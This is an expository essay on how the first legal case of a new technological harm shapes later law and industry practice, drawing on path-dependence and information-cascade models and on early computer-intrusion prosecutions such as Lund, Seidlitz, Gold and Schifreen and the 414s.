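# How the First Case of a New Technological Harm Shapes Lasting Law and Industry Practice

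## What a first case is and how it can shape later rules

New technologies sometimes cause harm of a kind that no court, regulator or company has dealt with before. For example, a student's program copies itself onto thousands of other people's computers, or a car driven by software kills a pedestrian. Officials then have to decide what to call the event, whom to hold responsible and which law to use, usually before anyone understands the technology well. People who face the next such event look back at those decisions. A *first case* is the event, prosecution, lawsuit or ruling that later decision-makers treat as the first of its kind, whether or not it came first.

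The few people who handle a first case, working quickly on one event that may be quite unusual, can end up setting the rule for thousands of later events that resemble it only loosely. This is ordinary in United States common law, the body of rules that judges build by deciding disputes. The jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes praised the common law because its judges settle the dispute first and work out the governing principle later.

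In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2006) doubted that making rules while deciding a particular case is a merit. A judge who announces a rule has to guess what future disputes will look like, but can see only the one in the courtroom. Schauer drew on psychological research to argue that the judge will overestimate how typical that dispute is. People estimate how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Their later estimates are also biased toward the first example they meet, even when someone has warned them about the effect, and they go on to look for that example's most striking features. Having to decide the case adds to the problem, because a judge who wants the right result for the parties will tend to choose whatever rule delivers it most directly.

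Schauer's best-known example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 libel case in which an Alabama official sued over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court had almost no experience with libel, and it adopted a rule that makes it very hard for public officials to win. No other country adopted that rule in the next forty years. Schauer argues that the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if someone had asked them for one on libel of public figures, though he does not say the rule they chose is wrong. He offers his examples as proof that this distortion occurs, but they don't show how often. In *The Trouble with Cases*, Schauer and Zeckhauser give a reason to expect it often: the incentives of litigation tend to bring unusual disputes to court and keep representative ones out.

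Judges also read earlier decisions and reason by analogy from them, which seems to widen their view in settled fields. This helps least with a first case, because few earlier cases closely resemble it. Legislators can in principle consider a whole class of events at once, but Schauer concedes that laws passed after a vivid disaster suffer from the same distortion.

First cases may matter less than this suggests. Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, dealt with the factory, the automobile and the internet by adjusting existing doctrines, and can deal with AI in the same way. If so, later rules depend mostly on the general law of negligence, and the chance details of the first dispute have little lasting effect. But Lior's own history includes workers' compensation, a statutory system that took most workplace injuries out of negligence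 suits. New harms have thus led both to adjustments of old doctrines and to lasting new rules, and which of these a given harm leads to has to be determined field by field.

### What "first" means

"First" is partly a label that people attach afterwards. In *The Neverending Quest for "Firsts"*, the Computer History Museum quotes the historian Mike Williams's remark that "anything can be a first if you put enough adjectives before the noun." The museum explains that whether a machine was the first computer depends on what the speaker means by "computer."

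The different firsts can be years apart, as they were for the Morris worm, a self-copying program that Cornell graduate student Robert Morris released onto the early internet in November 1988. Congress had already passed its first computer crime statute in 1984 and expanded it in 1986 as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Prosecutors indicted Morris in July 1989, a jury convicted him in January 1990, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 1991.

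Knight Lightning (1989), the pen name of an editor of the hacker magazine *Phrack*, reported that a federal judge in Chicago found 18-year-old Herbert Zinn guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for breaking into military and AT&T computers and taking 55 programs. Zinn received a nine-month prison sentence on February 14, 1989, five months before Robert Morris was indicted under the same act, though many accounts treat Morris's prosecution as the first. Morris's case is better remembered, probably in part because his worm disrupted so many machines and his appeal produced an opinion that later courts could cite.

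It helps to date the first event, the first prosecution or lawsuit, the first appellate ruling and the first statute separately, because years can pass between them and different people control each one.

### From event to norm

A *norm* is a rule that people expect each other to follow, whether it comes from law or industry practice. A harmful event can lead to a norm through a sequence of steps.

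Someone first has to frame the event, which means describing it in a way that settles what kind of problem it is, such as theft, trespass, accident or negligence. Early computer intrusion could be framed in several ways. *Hacking and Computer Crime*, a set of lecture notes from Loyola University Chicago, lists theft of service, because the intruder used a machine without paying for it; fraud; and impersonation, because the usual method was to log in with somebody else's password. Theft of service makes the computer's owner the victim, while impersonation draws attention to the person whose password the intruder used, who was often blamed and billed for the intrusion.

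The next step is an *enforcement choice*, a decision by a prosecutor, regulator or plaintiff about whom to pursue, if anyone, under which law and for what penalty. Declining to act also counts. It produces no document for lawyers to cite, but people in the industry may still draw conclusions from it.

If somebody does act, the matter may end in a ruling, a settlement or a new statute. Others then copy the result. A prosecutor reuses a charge that worked, a neighboring state borrows the wording of a law, or a company's lawyers write the terms of a competitor's settlement into their own policies. An outcome that nobody copies affects only the few parties it binds or embarrasses. Courts, legislators or the industry later revise the norm or keep it. Real events do not always follow this order, as the CFAA's dates show, and many stop at the description.

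### Rulings, statutes and settlements

How easily an early decision spreads depends on its legal force. A *precedent* is an earlier court ruling that later courts must follow or tend to follow. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025), a handout from Georgetown's law school, explains which rulings courts must follow in the federal system, which has 94 district (trial) courts, appeals courts above them and the Supreme Court at the top. A Supreme Court ruling binds every federal court. An appeals court's ruling binds the district courts in its region but no other appeals court, and a district court's ruling binds no other court. State courts form separate systems with their own hierarchies.

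Outside the courts it binds, a ruling is only persuasive, and its weight depends on how convincing its reasoning is. The 1991 decision in Morris's case bound federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but a judge in California was free to ignore it. The earliest ruling on a new technology usually comes from a trial court, so at the start it binds only the parties. Other judges who follow it do so for reasons other than legal duty.

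Unlike a court ruling, a statute does not require a dispute. It applies to everyone it covers from the day it takes effect. Legislators also use remedies that judges avoid. Rachlinski, responding to Schauer, notes that no court has ever set a fixed cap on liability for injuries, while state legislatures have often done so.

Courts still have to interpret statutes, and an early interpretation can be unusually hard to overturn. Writing for the Supreme Court in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC*, Justice Elena Kagan (2015) explained that respecting precedent "means sticking to some wrong decisions," because a correct decision would survive on its merits anyway. The Court requires a special justification to overrule itself, and it applies that requirement more strictly when the earlier ruling interpreted a statute, because Congress can amend the statute if it disagrees. This reasoning is sound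 as long as Congress is paying attention. When it is not, judges wait for legislators to act, legislators do nothing, and the early interpretation stays.

Settlements have the least formal force. A *consent order* is a settlement with a regulator, and it operates legally as a contract with one company. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) describe how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reaches these settlements. Staff investigate and draft a complaint with a proposed order. The company can then sign without admitting liability, but it gives up its right to judicial review and faces civil penalties if it breaks the terms. When they wrote, the FTC had issued more than 170 privacy complaints, and only one had produced a judicial opinion.

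Companies nevertheless study the orders closely. One privacy lawyer told Solove and Hartzog that he read every order as soon as it came out, because any company doing something similar could expect an investigation of its own. Solove and Hartzog conclude that the settlements work as common law. The International Center for Law & Economics disagrees in *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security*, arguing that the agency's process differs too much from ordinary litigation to produce the same kind of law. Both views can be right, because the orders do change what companies do, according to Solove and Hartzog's evidence, but hardly anyone has argued against the agency in court, so its reading of the law is mostly untested.

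### When an early choice is locked in

*Lock-in* is the state in which an early choice persists because changing it has become difficult, even if a better option exists. Railways are a standard example. According to the *Path Dependence* entry in the economic history encyclopedia EH.net, new lines nearly always adopted the track width of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another, and railways were reluctant to convert unless their neighbors did too. Laws are also connected to one another, and Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that how far a legal approach can change depends on how many other parts of the law rest on it.

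Calling a rule locked in is a stronger claim than calling it old. It requires evidence of four things:

1. A real alternative was available when the first case arose.
2. The first case helped decide against that alternative.
3. The choice spread to later cases.
4. The choice survived after the conditions that had favored it changed.

The second part is the hardest to show, because it depends on what would have happened without the first case. Researchers usually look at places that faced the same problem without the same first case, as Schauer did when he compared American libel law with that of other countries. His comparison is suggestive at best, because those countries also have different constitutions and a different press.

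*Kimble* shows how the test works on a real rule. In *Brulotte v. Thys Co.* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner cannot collect royalties for use of an invention after the patent expires. The Court could have let judges assess each royalty agreement by its effect on competition, but it chose a flat ban, which governed licenses for half a century. Stephen Kimble, who had sold Marvel a patent on a Spider-Man toy that shoots foam string, lost his royalties when the appeals court applied the ban, even though that court called it "counterintuitive." He asked the Supreme Court to drop the rule.

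People can reasonably disagree about the fourth part. By 2015 most scholars thought the ban made poor economic sense, and Kagan accepted their economics. She kept the rule anyway, noting that the patent statute behind it had not materially changed, that courts found the rule simple to apply, and that companies could often write contracts to avoid it. The rule therefore counts as locked in if a change in economic understanding is a change in conditions, but not if only a change in the law is. The appeals court's complaint is stronger evidence, because judges who apply a rule while doubting its reasoning are acting partly on the precedent itself.

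Persistence alone does not show *path dependence*, which means that a present outcome depends on the order of earlier events. Drivers have stopped at red lights for about a century because the rule works. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) separates three claims that people often confuse when they call an outcome path dependent, and illustrates them with the contest between the VHS and Beta videotape formats. In the first, the formats are equally good and chance favors VHS, so history matters but does no harm. In the second, Beta turns out to be better in ways nobody could have known when buyers were choosing, so the result is regrettable but nobody made an avoidable mistake. In the third, people know that Beta is better and have a workable way to get it, but VHS wins anyway. Only the third outcome is an error that someone could have corrected. Even then,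 the gain from switching must exceed its cost for the change to be an improvement.

Most first cases of a new harm probably fall among the regrettable outcomes, because the people deciding them know so little. A finding of lock-in therefore doesn't show that the original judge or prosecutor decided badly. It raises the separate question of whether changing the rule now would be worth the trouble.

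Evidence from markets does not settle how common lock-in is in law. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, report that claims of lock-in to inferior choices lack empirical support in private markets, and that less is known outside them. Because nobody can buy out a bad precedent, law lacks the correction that markets get when a company profits by offering a better product. Roe (1996), in *Chaos and Evolution in Law and Economics*, argues that very inefficient arrangements tend to die out, but that accidents and problems that no longer exist help determine which of the tolerable ones survive. This middle position fits law fairly well. On that view, a rule's long life shows little more than that people can live with it.

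### The historical cases

Five American events have records long enough to test how a first case shapes later rules. They differ in who acted first, and so in what later decision-makers could copy. Of the five, people now cite the worm most readily in discussions of AI. A Harvard Law School article on a course about AI and national security describes it as the event that persuaded early internet users of the need for organized defenses and stronger computer crime laws.

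| Event | Date | Harm | First official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions by the "414s," a group of young hackers from Milwaukee | 1983 | Unauthorized entry into computers at a nuclear weapons laboratory, a hospital and other institutions | FBI investigation, followed by hearings in Congress |
| Morris worm | November 1988 | Thousands of computers infected, an estimated 10% of those connected | FBI investigation |
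| Breach of California's state payroll database | April 2002 | Exposure of personal records of about 265,000 state employees | State inquiry, then a breach notification law that September |
| Fatal crash of a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system, Florida | May 2016 | Death of the driver | Investigation by the federal auto safety regulator |
| Fatal crash of an Uber automated test car, Arizona | March 2018 | Death of a pedestrian | Police and federal crash investigations; the governor suspended Uber's testing |

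## Why courts tend to follow an early ruling

Judges often follow an early ruling that does not bind them. It hardly matters which court went first if later judges have checked the ruling's reasoning and agree with it, but if they follow it mainly because it already exists, a different first ruling would have led to different law.

### Three forms of path dependence

In *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway argues that respect for precedent makes the law path dependent in three ways. In one, which she calls increasing returns, each decision makes the next more likely to go the same way, because lawyers have a ruling to cite, judges save themselves work by adopting it, and companies arrange their business around it.

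A mathematical model called a Pólya urn illustrates how much the first step can matter. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this many times. Before the first draw, every long-run share of red between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If the first ball is red, the probability density of the long-run share, x, becomes 2x, because the chance of drawing red first is proportional to x. The long-run share of red then averages 2/3, and red ends up in the majority with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4.

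Later draws matter much less than the first, which moves the share of red from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3. The hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The color not drawn first still ends up ahead one time in four. The share of red can settle near 60% as easily as near 95%, so the urn need not end up nearly all one color. The comparison with courts is loose, because judges, unlike the player, have reasons to prefer one option to another.

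Hathaway borrows another form of path dependence from evolutionary biology, in which law stays much the same for long periods and then changes abruptly, building on what was there before. *The Path Dependence of the Law* suggests a reason for the long stable periods: a judge who sees nothing new in a dispute can apply the precedent without justifying it, and so is less likely to notice that conditions have changed. New York's highest court made an abrupt change in 1916, when it let a consumer sue a car manufacturer for negligence without having a contract with the company. Schauer cites the case as an example of judges making law. Courts already allowed such suits over inherently dangerous products, so the judges were widening an existing exception to the contract requirement.

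The order in which courts consider the possible answers can also decide the outcome, which Hathaway calls sequencing. For example, three judges might have to settle what the maker of a new machine owes to people the machine injures. Under strict liability the maker pays for every injury, and under negligence it pays only if it was careless. Judge C dislikes inquiries into carelessness and wants a clear rule, whether it favors the maker or the injured person.

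| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strict liability | Negligence | No liability |
| B | Negligence | No liability | Strict liability |
| C | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |

If the first lawsuit asks the court to choose between strict liability and negligence, judges A and C vote for strict liability. If a later lawsuit offers a choice between strict liability and no liability, B and C vote for no liability. Had the first lawsuit instead offered negligence or no liability, A and B would have chosen negligence, and A and C would have replaced it with strict liability in a later lawsuit. Provided that precedent keeps the judges from reopening an option they have already rejected, makers pay nothing after the first sequence and pay for every injury after the second, although no judge has changed their mind. The order of the lawsuits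 can matter in this way only under an unusual pattern of preferences, in which no rule would win a majority against each of the others.

Regulators who work case by case face similar limits. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* applies the theory to the FTC's privacy settlements and warns that adapting the law one precedent at a time can close off policy options. Even a novel remedy such as algorithmic disgorgement (an order to delete software built with improperly obtained data) can leave the existing idea of harm unchanged. *Path Dependence and Legal Development* points out that path dependence can also affect whether the law deals with a problem at all.

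### How a line of courts can settle on a mistake

None of this shows how likely an early mistake is to last. Estimating that requires a model in which one answer is right. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) supplied one in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. An *information cascade* is a run of decisions in which each decider follows earlier ones and sets aside their own evidence. In the model, people have good reason to do this, because what others have done is better evidence than what any one person knows.

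Suppose courts face the same question one after another, and the question has one right answer and one wrong one. Each court studies the question and forms its own judgment, which is right 70% of the time. It can see how earlier courts ruled but not why. It wants to rule correctly, and it flips a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

1. The first court has only its own judgment, so it rules correctly 70% of the time.
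2. The second court follows the first if its own judgment agrees. If not, the two judgments carry equal weight and it flips a coin. After a correct first ruling, it therefore rules correctly 85% of the time (70% plus half of 30%). After a mistaken one, it repeats the mistake 65% of the time (30% plus half of 70%).
3. If the first two courts agree, the third follows them even when its own judgment points the other way. Its judgment cancels out the first ruling, and the second ruling tips the balance, because a second court is more likely to agree with a correct ruling (85%) than with a mistaken one (65%). Every later court is in the same position, so the line of cases has settled.
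4. If the first two courts disagree, their rulings cancel out, and the third court starts afresh as if it were the first.

The first two courts are both right with probability 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5%, and both wrong with probability 0.30 × 0.65 = 19.5%. When they disagree, which happens the remaining 21% of the time, the process restarts. The chance that the courts eventually settle on the wrong rule is 19.5 / (59.5 + 19.5), or about 25%.

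The chance that the line of cases goes wrong depends heavily on the first ruling. If the first court errs, the chance is about 74%, because the second court repeats the error 65% of the time and otherwise the process restarts with a 25% chance of ending badly. If the first court is right, the chance falls to about 4%, because the line can go wrong only when the second court disagrees. That happens 15% of the time, and the process then restarts with the same 25% chance of ending badly.

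The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives these results:

| Chance that each court's own judgment is right | Line settles on the wrong rule | If the first court errs | If the first court is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 81% | 7% |
| 70% | 25% | 74% | 4% |
| 80% | 14% | 66% | 1% |
| 90% | 6% | 58% | 0.3% |

Even if every court's own judgment is right 90% of the time, a mistaken first ruling leads to a lasting mistake more often than not. Courts dealing with an unfamiliar technology are probably nearer the top of the table, though nobody has measured their accuracy.

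The mistakes last because later courts follow earlier rulings instead of using their own information. If 11 courts judged independently with 70% accuracy, a majority of them would be right about 92% of the time. In the model, 79% of lines of cases settle after two rulings and 96% after four, and rulings after that add no information. Fifty courts may therefore agree on a rule that only two of them examined, and one of those two may have decided by a coin flip.

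A cascade is also fragile because little evidence supports it. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the model to explain why widespread behavior can change suddenly, since a modest amount of new public information may outweigh that evidence. A widely read study or a well-argued dissent might similarly lead courts to depart from a line of cases.

Small differences in how much judges defer to one another can have large effects on the law. If a court in doubt trusts its own judgment instead of flipping a coin, the chance of settling on the wrong rule falls from 25% to about 16%. After a mistaken first ruling, that chance falls from 74% to about 41%.

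*Stampede to Judgment* (Daughety and Reinganum 1999) models how appeals courts influence one another. Each court has private information about how the Supreme Court would interpret the law, and sees what other appeals courts have decided in similar cases. Those decisions aren't binding on it, but they are evidence of how the Supreme Court would rule. As decisions accumulate, courts rely more on them and less on their own information, and may begin to herd. A mistake in this model is a wrong prediction of the Supreme Court's interpretation, which is narrower than adopting a bad rule. The paper's example is a law whose basic provision the Supreme Court struck down after earlier rulings had upheld it. Herding would explain those rulings, but so would several courts independently making the same reasonable mistake.

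The model is most relevant where courts have no duty to follow each other. In *Pfadabhängigkeit und Recht*, Schröter (2024) similarly proposes path dependence as an explanation for informal structures in the law, as opposed to those that formal rules create.

### How real courts differ from the model

Several of the assumptions behind the 25% figure don't hold in real courts, so it is not an estimate for them. Most of these differences make a lasting mistake less likely.

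Courts in the model see only outcomes, but real judges publish reasons, so a later judge can tell whether an earlier court examined the question itself or only cited another decision. Fifty rulings that rest on the same two opinions should then count for little more than two. This helps only if judges read the opinions to check for that, and a busy judge may just count the rulings.

Litigation also brings in new evidence. The side hurt by an established rule has a strong reason to hire a lawyer who will argue that the earlier courts were wrong and who may offer facts those courts never saw. How well this works depends on who is in court. A large company that faces the same rule repeatedly can afford to challenge it, while someone with a single small claim may settle.

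Appeals provide another check, because a higher court can end a mistaken line of cases with one decision, but few disputes get that far. According to Schauer, the Supreme Court decided 83 of the 7,781 cases before it with full opinions in its 2003 term. Judges may also rule with a possible appeal in mind. *Careerist Judges* extends Daughety and Reinganum's approach by modeling a judge who considers how a ruling will affect the chance of an appeal, knowing that a losing party appeals when it expects to win a reversal. If that party sees a long line of agreeing cases and decides not to appeal, a higher court has no chance to correct any mistake in them.

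In the model, every court also decides exactly the same question. Real disputes differ, so a judge who dislikes an earlier ruling can *distinguish* it by holding that it does not apply because the facts are different. This lets a court limit a bad rule without declaring it wrong.

Two other features of real courts work in the opposite direction. First, the model assumes that courts make their mistakes independently, but judges have similar training and may hear from the same few experts on a new technology. If they share a misunderstanding, most of their rulings can be wrong even when no court follows another. Second, once an appeals court has ruled, the trial courts below it have to follow the ruling even if they disagree. They seem to take that duty seriously. *Judicial Compliance in District Courts*, a study of federal courts, found evidence that judges want to follow the law and do not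 act only on their policy preferences. These courts assign cases at random, which keeps judges from attracting the cases that suit them.

### Whether a concrete case helps the judge

The cascade model takes the first court's accuracy as given. Schauer argues that judges mistake the dispute before them for a typical one, which suggests that this accuracy is low. Another of his examples is *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), in which the Supreme Court decided what expert testimony trial judges should allow. The expert blamed a tire's failure on a manufacturing or design defect, although the tire had worn bald and been badly repaired several times. The Court wrote a rule well suited to keeping out dubious experts, but it had no serious data on how often such experts appear.

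One traditional defense of the common law is that a real dispute supplies information that a lawmaker working in the abstract would lack. Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* gives some evidence for this. In one logic puzzle, people decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Fewer than 25% choose correctly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but about 75% do when it is about underage drinking in a bar. Legislators, who write rules in the abstract, often fail to foresee how people will use them. For example, Congress wrote a racketeering law to fight the Mafia, but prosecutors and private parties later applied it in other ways.

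Schauer accepts that cases provide information, but he argues that the psychological research already accounts for this. People do learn something about hurricanes from one that struck last week, but they still overestimate the chance of another. He concludes that vivid examples mislead people on balance. I would draw the line between informative and misleading cases differently.

The experiments behind his argument test how well people estimate frequencies, while the card puzzle tests how well they apply a rule. A concrete case may well help a judge see how a rule would work on similar facts but still mislead the judge about how common such facts are.

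Sherwin replies in *Judges as Rulemakers* that judges' habit of consulting earlier decisions offsets some of this distortion. However, she offers no data, and the habit helps least in a first case.

Schauer and Sherwin also consider whether courts later correct their mistakes. Schauer thinks correction will lag, because a court can only fix a rule when somebody brings a suitable case. Once a ruling has made the answer clear, even if it is wrong, people it disfavors tend to settle or never sue. Some economists argue the opposite, that inefficient rules impose larger losses and so attract more challenges. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the people a rule hurts can afford to challenge it.

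The proposed remedies all give a first case less weight. Schauer would have courts decide it on narrow grounds and put off announcing a general rule until they have seen more disputes. Hathaway would relax the duty to follow precedent where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. Sherwin suggests that courts not treat a rule as binding until they have endorsed it in a significant number of decisions. But as the cascade model shows, later courts may only be copying the first, so judges would have to count only the courts that had examined the question for themselves.

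### How later courts revise an early rule

Distinguishing may improve the law as well as limit the damage from a bad ruling. Suppose the first court makes shops liable whenever a customer slips on a wet floor. A later judge who sympathizes with shopkeepers cannot discard that rule, but can hold that it does not cover a shop that put up a warning sign. Even if the judge is biased, the law now takes account of a relevant fact that the first court ignored.

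The economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer turned this idea into a formal model in 2007. In their model, as summarized in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010), courts distinguish earlier cases instead of overruling them, so they keep the knowledge those cases contain and add to it. The law therefore improves on average, even if it never becomes fully efficient. On this account, an early ruling persists, but later courts refine it.

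Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, model judges who replace rules they dislike with rules they prefer, even though overruling burdens them. In this model, the law swings between the rules different judges prefer and rarely converges on an efficient one. Making it easier to discard a bad first ruling, as Hathaway suggests, could therefore make the law less stable without improving it.

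To test whether the law converges, Niblett and colleagues followed the economic loss rule through the state courts. The rule prevents people from suing in tort over a purely financial loss. If a builder installs windows badly and they let in rain, the owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of refitting them and has to rely on a contract or warranty. The owner can, however, sue in tort over any furniture the rain ruins. California's highest court gave the rule its modern form in 1965, in a case about a truck with defective brakes. In the same year a New Jersey court rejected the rule and let a customer recover from the manufacturer of a defective carpet, so later courts had two early rulings to choose from.

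The researchers collected 461 state appellate decisions on construction disputes from 1970 to 2005 and recorded whether each court applied the rule or made an exception. Courts made exceptions in 171 of them, or 37%. Most were exceptions that nearly all states accept, such as fraud, but 57 were idiosyncratic, meaning courts elsewhere had rejected them.

For about twenty years, the law seemed to be settling. Exceptions became steadily less common until the early 1990s, and the paper notes that it would have reported convergence if it had been written ten years earlier. Then exceptions, including idiosyncratic ones, became more common again, although no change in the economics of construction explained the increase. Part of it came from plaintiffs making fewer claims of negligence and more of fraud and misrepresentation, which the rule was less likely to block. That shift does not explain the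 idiosyncratic exceptions, most of which other courts had already considered and rejected.

States also differed in how often their courts made exceptions to the rule. Among the five states with the most cases, California, which gave the rule its modern form, was the most lenient. Its courts made exceptions in 53% of decisions, compared with 16% in New York. Exceptions were becoming rarer in California and more common in Florida. Geography, economic growth, the way states choose judges and the judges' ideology did not explain the differences.

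The Supreme Court's endorsement of the economic loss rule had little lasting effect on state courts. The Court adopted the rule in a 1986 shipping case, which did not bind state courts deciding construction disputes. A study of those disputes found that state courts citing the decision denied recovery 76% of the time, compared with 63% in later cases that did not cite it. But it found no effect on how quickly state courts converged, and citations declined after the early 1990s. Some judges, the study suggests, may have cited the Court to lend prestige to a result they had already chosen.

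These findings are evidence against the idea that courts across the country will usually follow one early ruling. If courts mostly followed rulings from other states, the law should have become more uniform, but it didn't. The findings also give little support to the hope that distinguishing earlier cases steadily improves the law. According to the paper, distinguishing was the main reason the states failed to converge, because courts used it to create exceptions that other courts then refused to adopt.

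The study is less informative about lock-in within a state, where precedent binds courts and the law may be settled even without national agreement. In states with more than ten cases, the first ten decisions were more likely than later ones to contain idiosyncratic exceptions. This suggests that courts abandon some of these exceptions as they gain experience, although the early decisions also tend to come from years when such exceptions were more common nationally. The researchers did not compare states by the outcome of their first ruling, which would test a first case's influence more directly. The study also covers only one rule, the economic loss rule, in one industry, where the parties can usually protect themselves by contract.

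Farnsworth's *The Economic Loss Rule* describes the rule as a continuing source of confusion, with boundaries that vary by state. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, has tried to define the rule clearly in one of its Restatements, which are published summaries of the law. State courts can adopt that definition but are not required to.

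## Choosing the legal category: early computer intrusions

Before courts can follow or distinguish an early ruling, someone must decide which area of law the harm belongs to. For computer intrusion, that decision took more than a decade. According to the legal scholar Orin Kerr in *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003), Florida passed the first American computer crime law in 1978. Until then, prosecutors charged intruders under laws written for other offenses, usually theft.

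### Theft, fraud and forgery

In 1974, Charles Lund, a graduate student in statistics at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, needed the university's computer for his dissertation. His adviser had neglected to arrange an account for him, so he used other people's. Users handed in punched cards with an account number and collected the results from a locked box. When an investigator confronted Lund, he gave up seven keys to boxes assigned to others. The director of the computer center estimated that he had used as much as $26,384 of computer time. A judge convicted him of grand larceny and gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence.

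The Supreme Court of Virginia, in *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977), reversed Lund's conviction for grand larceny. Larceny meant taking and carrying away someone's goods, and nobody can carry away computer time. The printouts were goods, but grand larceny required a value of $100, and the director had testified that they were worth no more than scrap paper. Four faculty members said that Lund would, or probably would, have received the computer time if he had asked properly.

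A California court had already held in 1972, before *Lund*, that computer "impulses" were too intangible for the theft law. But *Lund* came from a state's highest court, and the legislature responded quickly. Virginia CLE's *Virginia Business Torts* (2019) recounts that the state passed a law in 1978 making computer time and services property, and replaced it with a full computer crime act in 1984. Virginia therefore extended an existing legal category before it adopted a new one.

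Federal prosecutors had more success with fraud charges. Bertram Seidlitz had helped set up a computer system that Optimum Systems ran in Maryland for a federal energy agency. Six months after he resigned, he dialed into it using a supervisor's initials and copied the source code of a text-editing program. Someone noticed because the supervisor was standing nearby and wasn't using the computer. Prosecutors charged Seidlitz with two counts of wire fraud and one of transporting stolen property across state lines. The trial judge dismissed the stolen property count, but the jury convicted him of fraud.

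In *United States v. Seidlitz* (1978), the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict. The court reasoned that the jury could treat the software as property because the company had spent heavily on adapting it, gained a multimillion-dollar advantage from it and kept outsiders away from it. The charge also depended on where Seidlitz made his calls, because wire fraud covers only interstate and foreign communications. Prosecutors charged him over calls from his office in Virginia to the computers in Maryland, but not over the calls he made from his home in Maryland.

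In answering Seidlitz's complaint about surveillance, the judges also remarked that he had "intruded or trespassed" on the company's property as effectively as if he had broken into the building. Trespass was not the crime at issue, but the judges readily made the comparison six years before Congress wrote it into law.

British prosecutors charged Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold with forgery. Between October 1984 and January 1985, the two men had used other people's identification numbers and passwords to enter Prestel, an information service run by British Telecom. They altered data and ran up charges on customers' accounts, mostly to show off their skill. The forgery law required a "false instrument," a term that included devices on which information is "recorded or stored." Near the end of the trial, the judge had to ask the prosecution what the instrument was. Prosecutors eventually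 settled on a part of Prestel's computer, during the brief moment when it held the password for checking.

A jury convicted both men, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. The House of Lords upheld that decision in *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988), ruling that holding a password for an instant and then erasing it was not recording or storing it. The Court of Appeal had also found it absurd to treat the same machine as both the forged instrument and the thing deceived. It called the prosecution a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into a law not designed for them, and said Parliament should decide whether to make such conduct a crime.

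A member of Parliament had already asked whether the government would amend the forgery law to cover hacking (Hansard, 1987). That would have kept intrusion in an existing legal category, as Virginia did at first. Parliament instead passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which made unauthorized access a separate offense.

### Why property law failed

Trespass and burglary laws generally required part of a person's body to cross a threshold, so they were a poor fit for computer break-ins, even though they seem the obvious categories. Kerr found no criminal case that used them against a computer intruder. Theft law was easier to stretch, but it required the owner to lose something, and the company still had its software after Seidlitz's intrusion.

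According to Kerr, courts dealt with this by asking, in effect, whether the intrusion had done any damage. One appeals court upheld the conviction of a drug enforcement agent who copied undercover agents' names from a government computer and planned to sell the names to drug dealers. Another found no crime when a defense employee stored documents about ballroom dancing on a classified system. The results were sensible, but theft had become what Kerr calls "the law of harm," and people could not tell in advance what it prohibited.

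This account rests on a handful of rulings, some of which came after Congress had passed a computer crime law. *Lund* fits it poorly, because the university valued the unauthorized use at thousands of dollars and the court still found no theft. Either way, theft law did not address the intrusion itself. Donald Ingraham, a state prosecutor who favored new laws, compared relying on theft law to abolishing the crime of burglary and charging a man who breaks into a shop with stealing its floor space.

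### The 414s and *WarGames*

The 414s took their name from Milwaukee's area code. Their intrusions became public in the summer of 1983, shortly after the release of *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Seventeen-year-old Neal Patrick, the best known of the group, appeared on the cover of *Newsweek* and on television talk shows.

Despite the publicity, prosecutors pursued only misdemeanors, according to the Associated Press (2015). The maker of a documentary about the group told WPR, in *Documentary Tells Story Milwaukee Teens Who Became Computer Hacking Pioneers*, that prosecutors had a choice between felony wire fraud and an approach that would not ruin the teenagers' lives. As he remembered it, they used a law against harassing telephone calls. This choice is weak evidence of a gap in the law, because an appeals court had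 approved wire fraud charges against an intruder five years earlier, and leniency toward teenagers explains the choice at least as well.

The 414s weren't the first schoolchildren to break into computers. *Computer Crime (1 of 2)*, a 1983 file kept by the White House lawyer John Roberts, contains testimony that Floyd Clarke, an FBI official, prepared for Congress that October. Clarke described middle school students in New York who had entered more than 20 computers in the United States and Canada in 1980. They had destroyed a Canadian firm's inventory and billing records, which took the firm substantial effort to replace. People treat the 414s as the first case, probably because the public had just learned from a popular film what to make of such break-ins.

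Patrick testified before a House subcommittee on September 26, 1983, although the Associated Press article places him in the Senate. In *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials credited news reports about the 414s with drawing attention to weak security. But it concluded that the greatest threat came from authorized users, and it mainly recommended a national commission to study the whole subject. The subcommittee belonged to the science committee, while the criminal law went through the Judiciary Committee.

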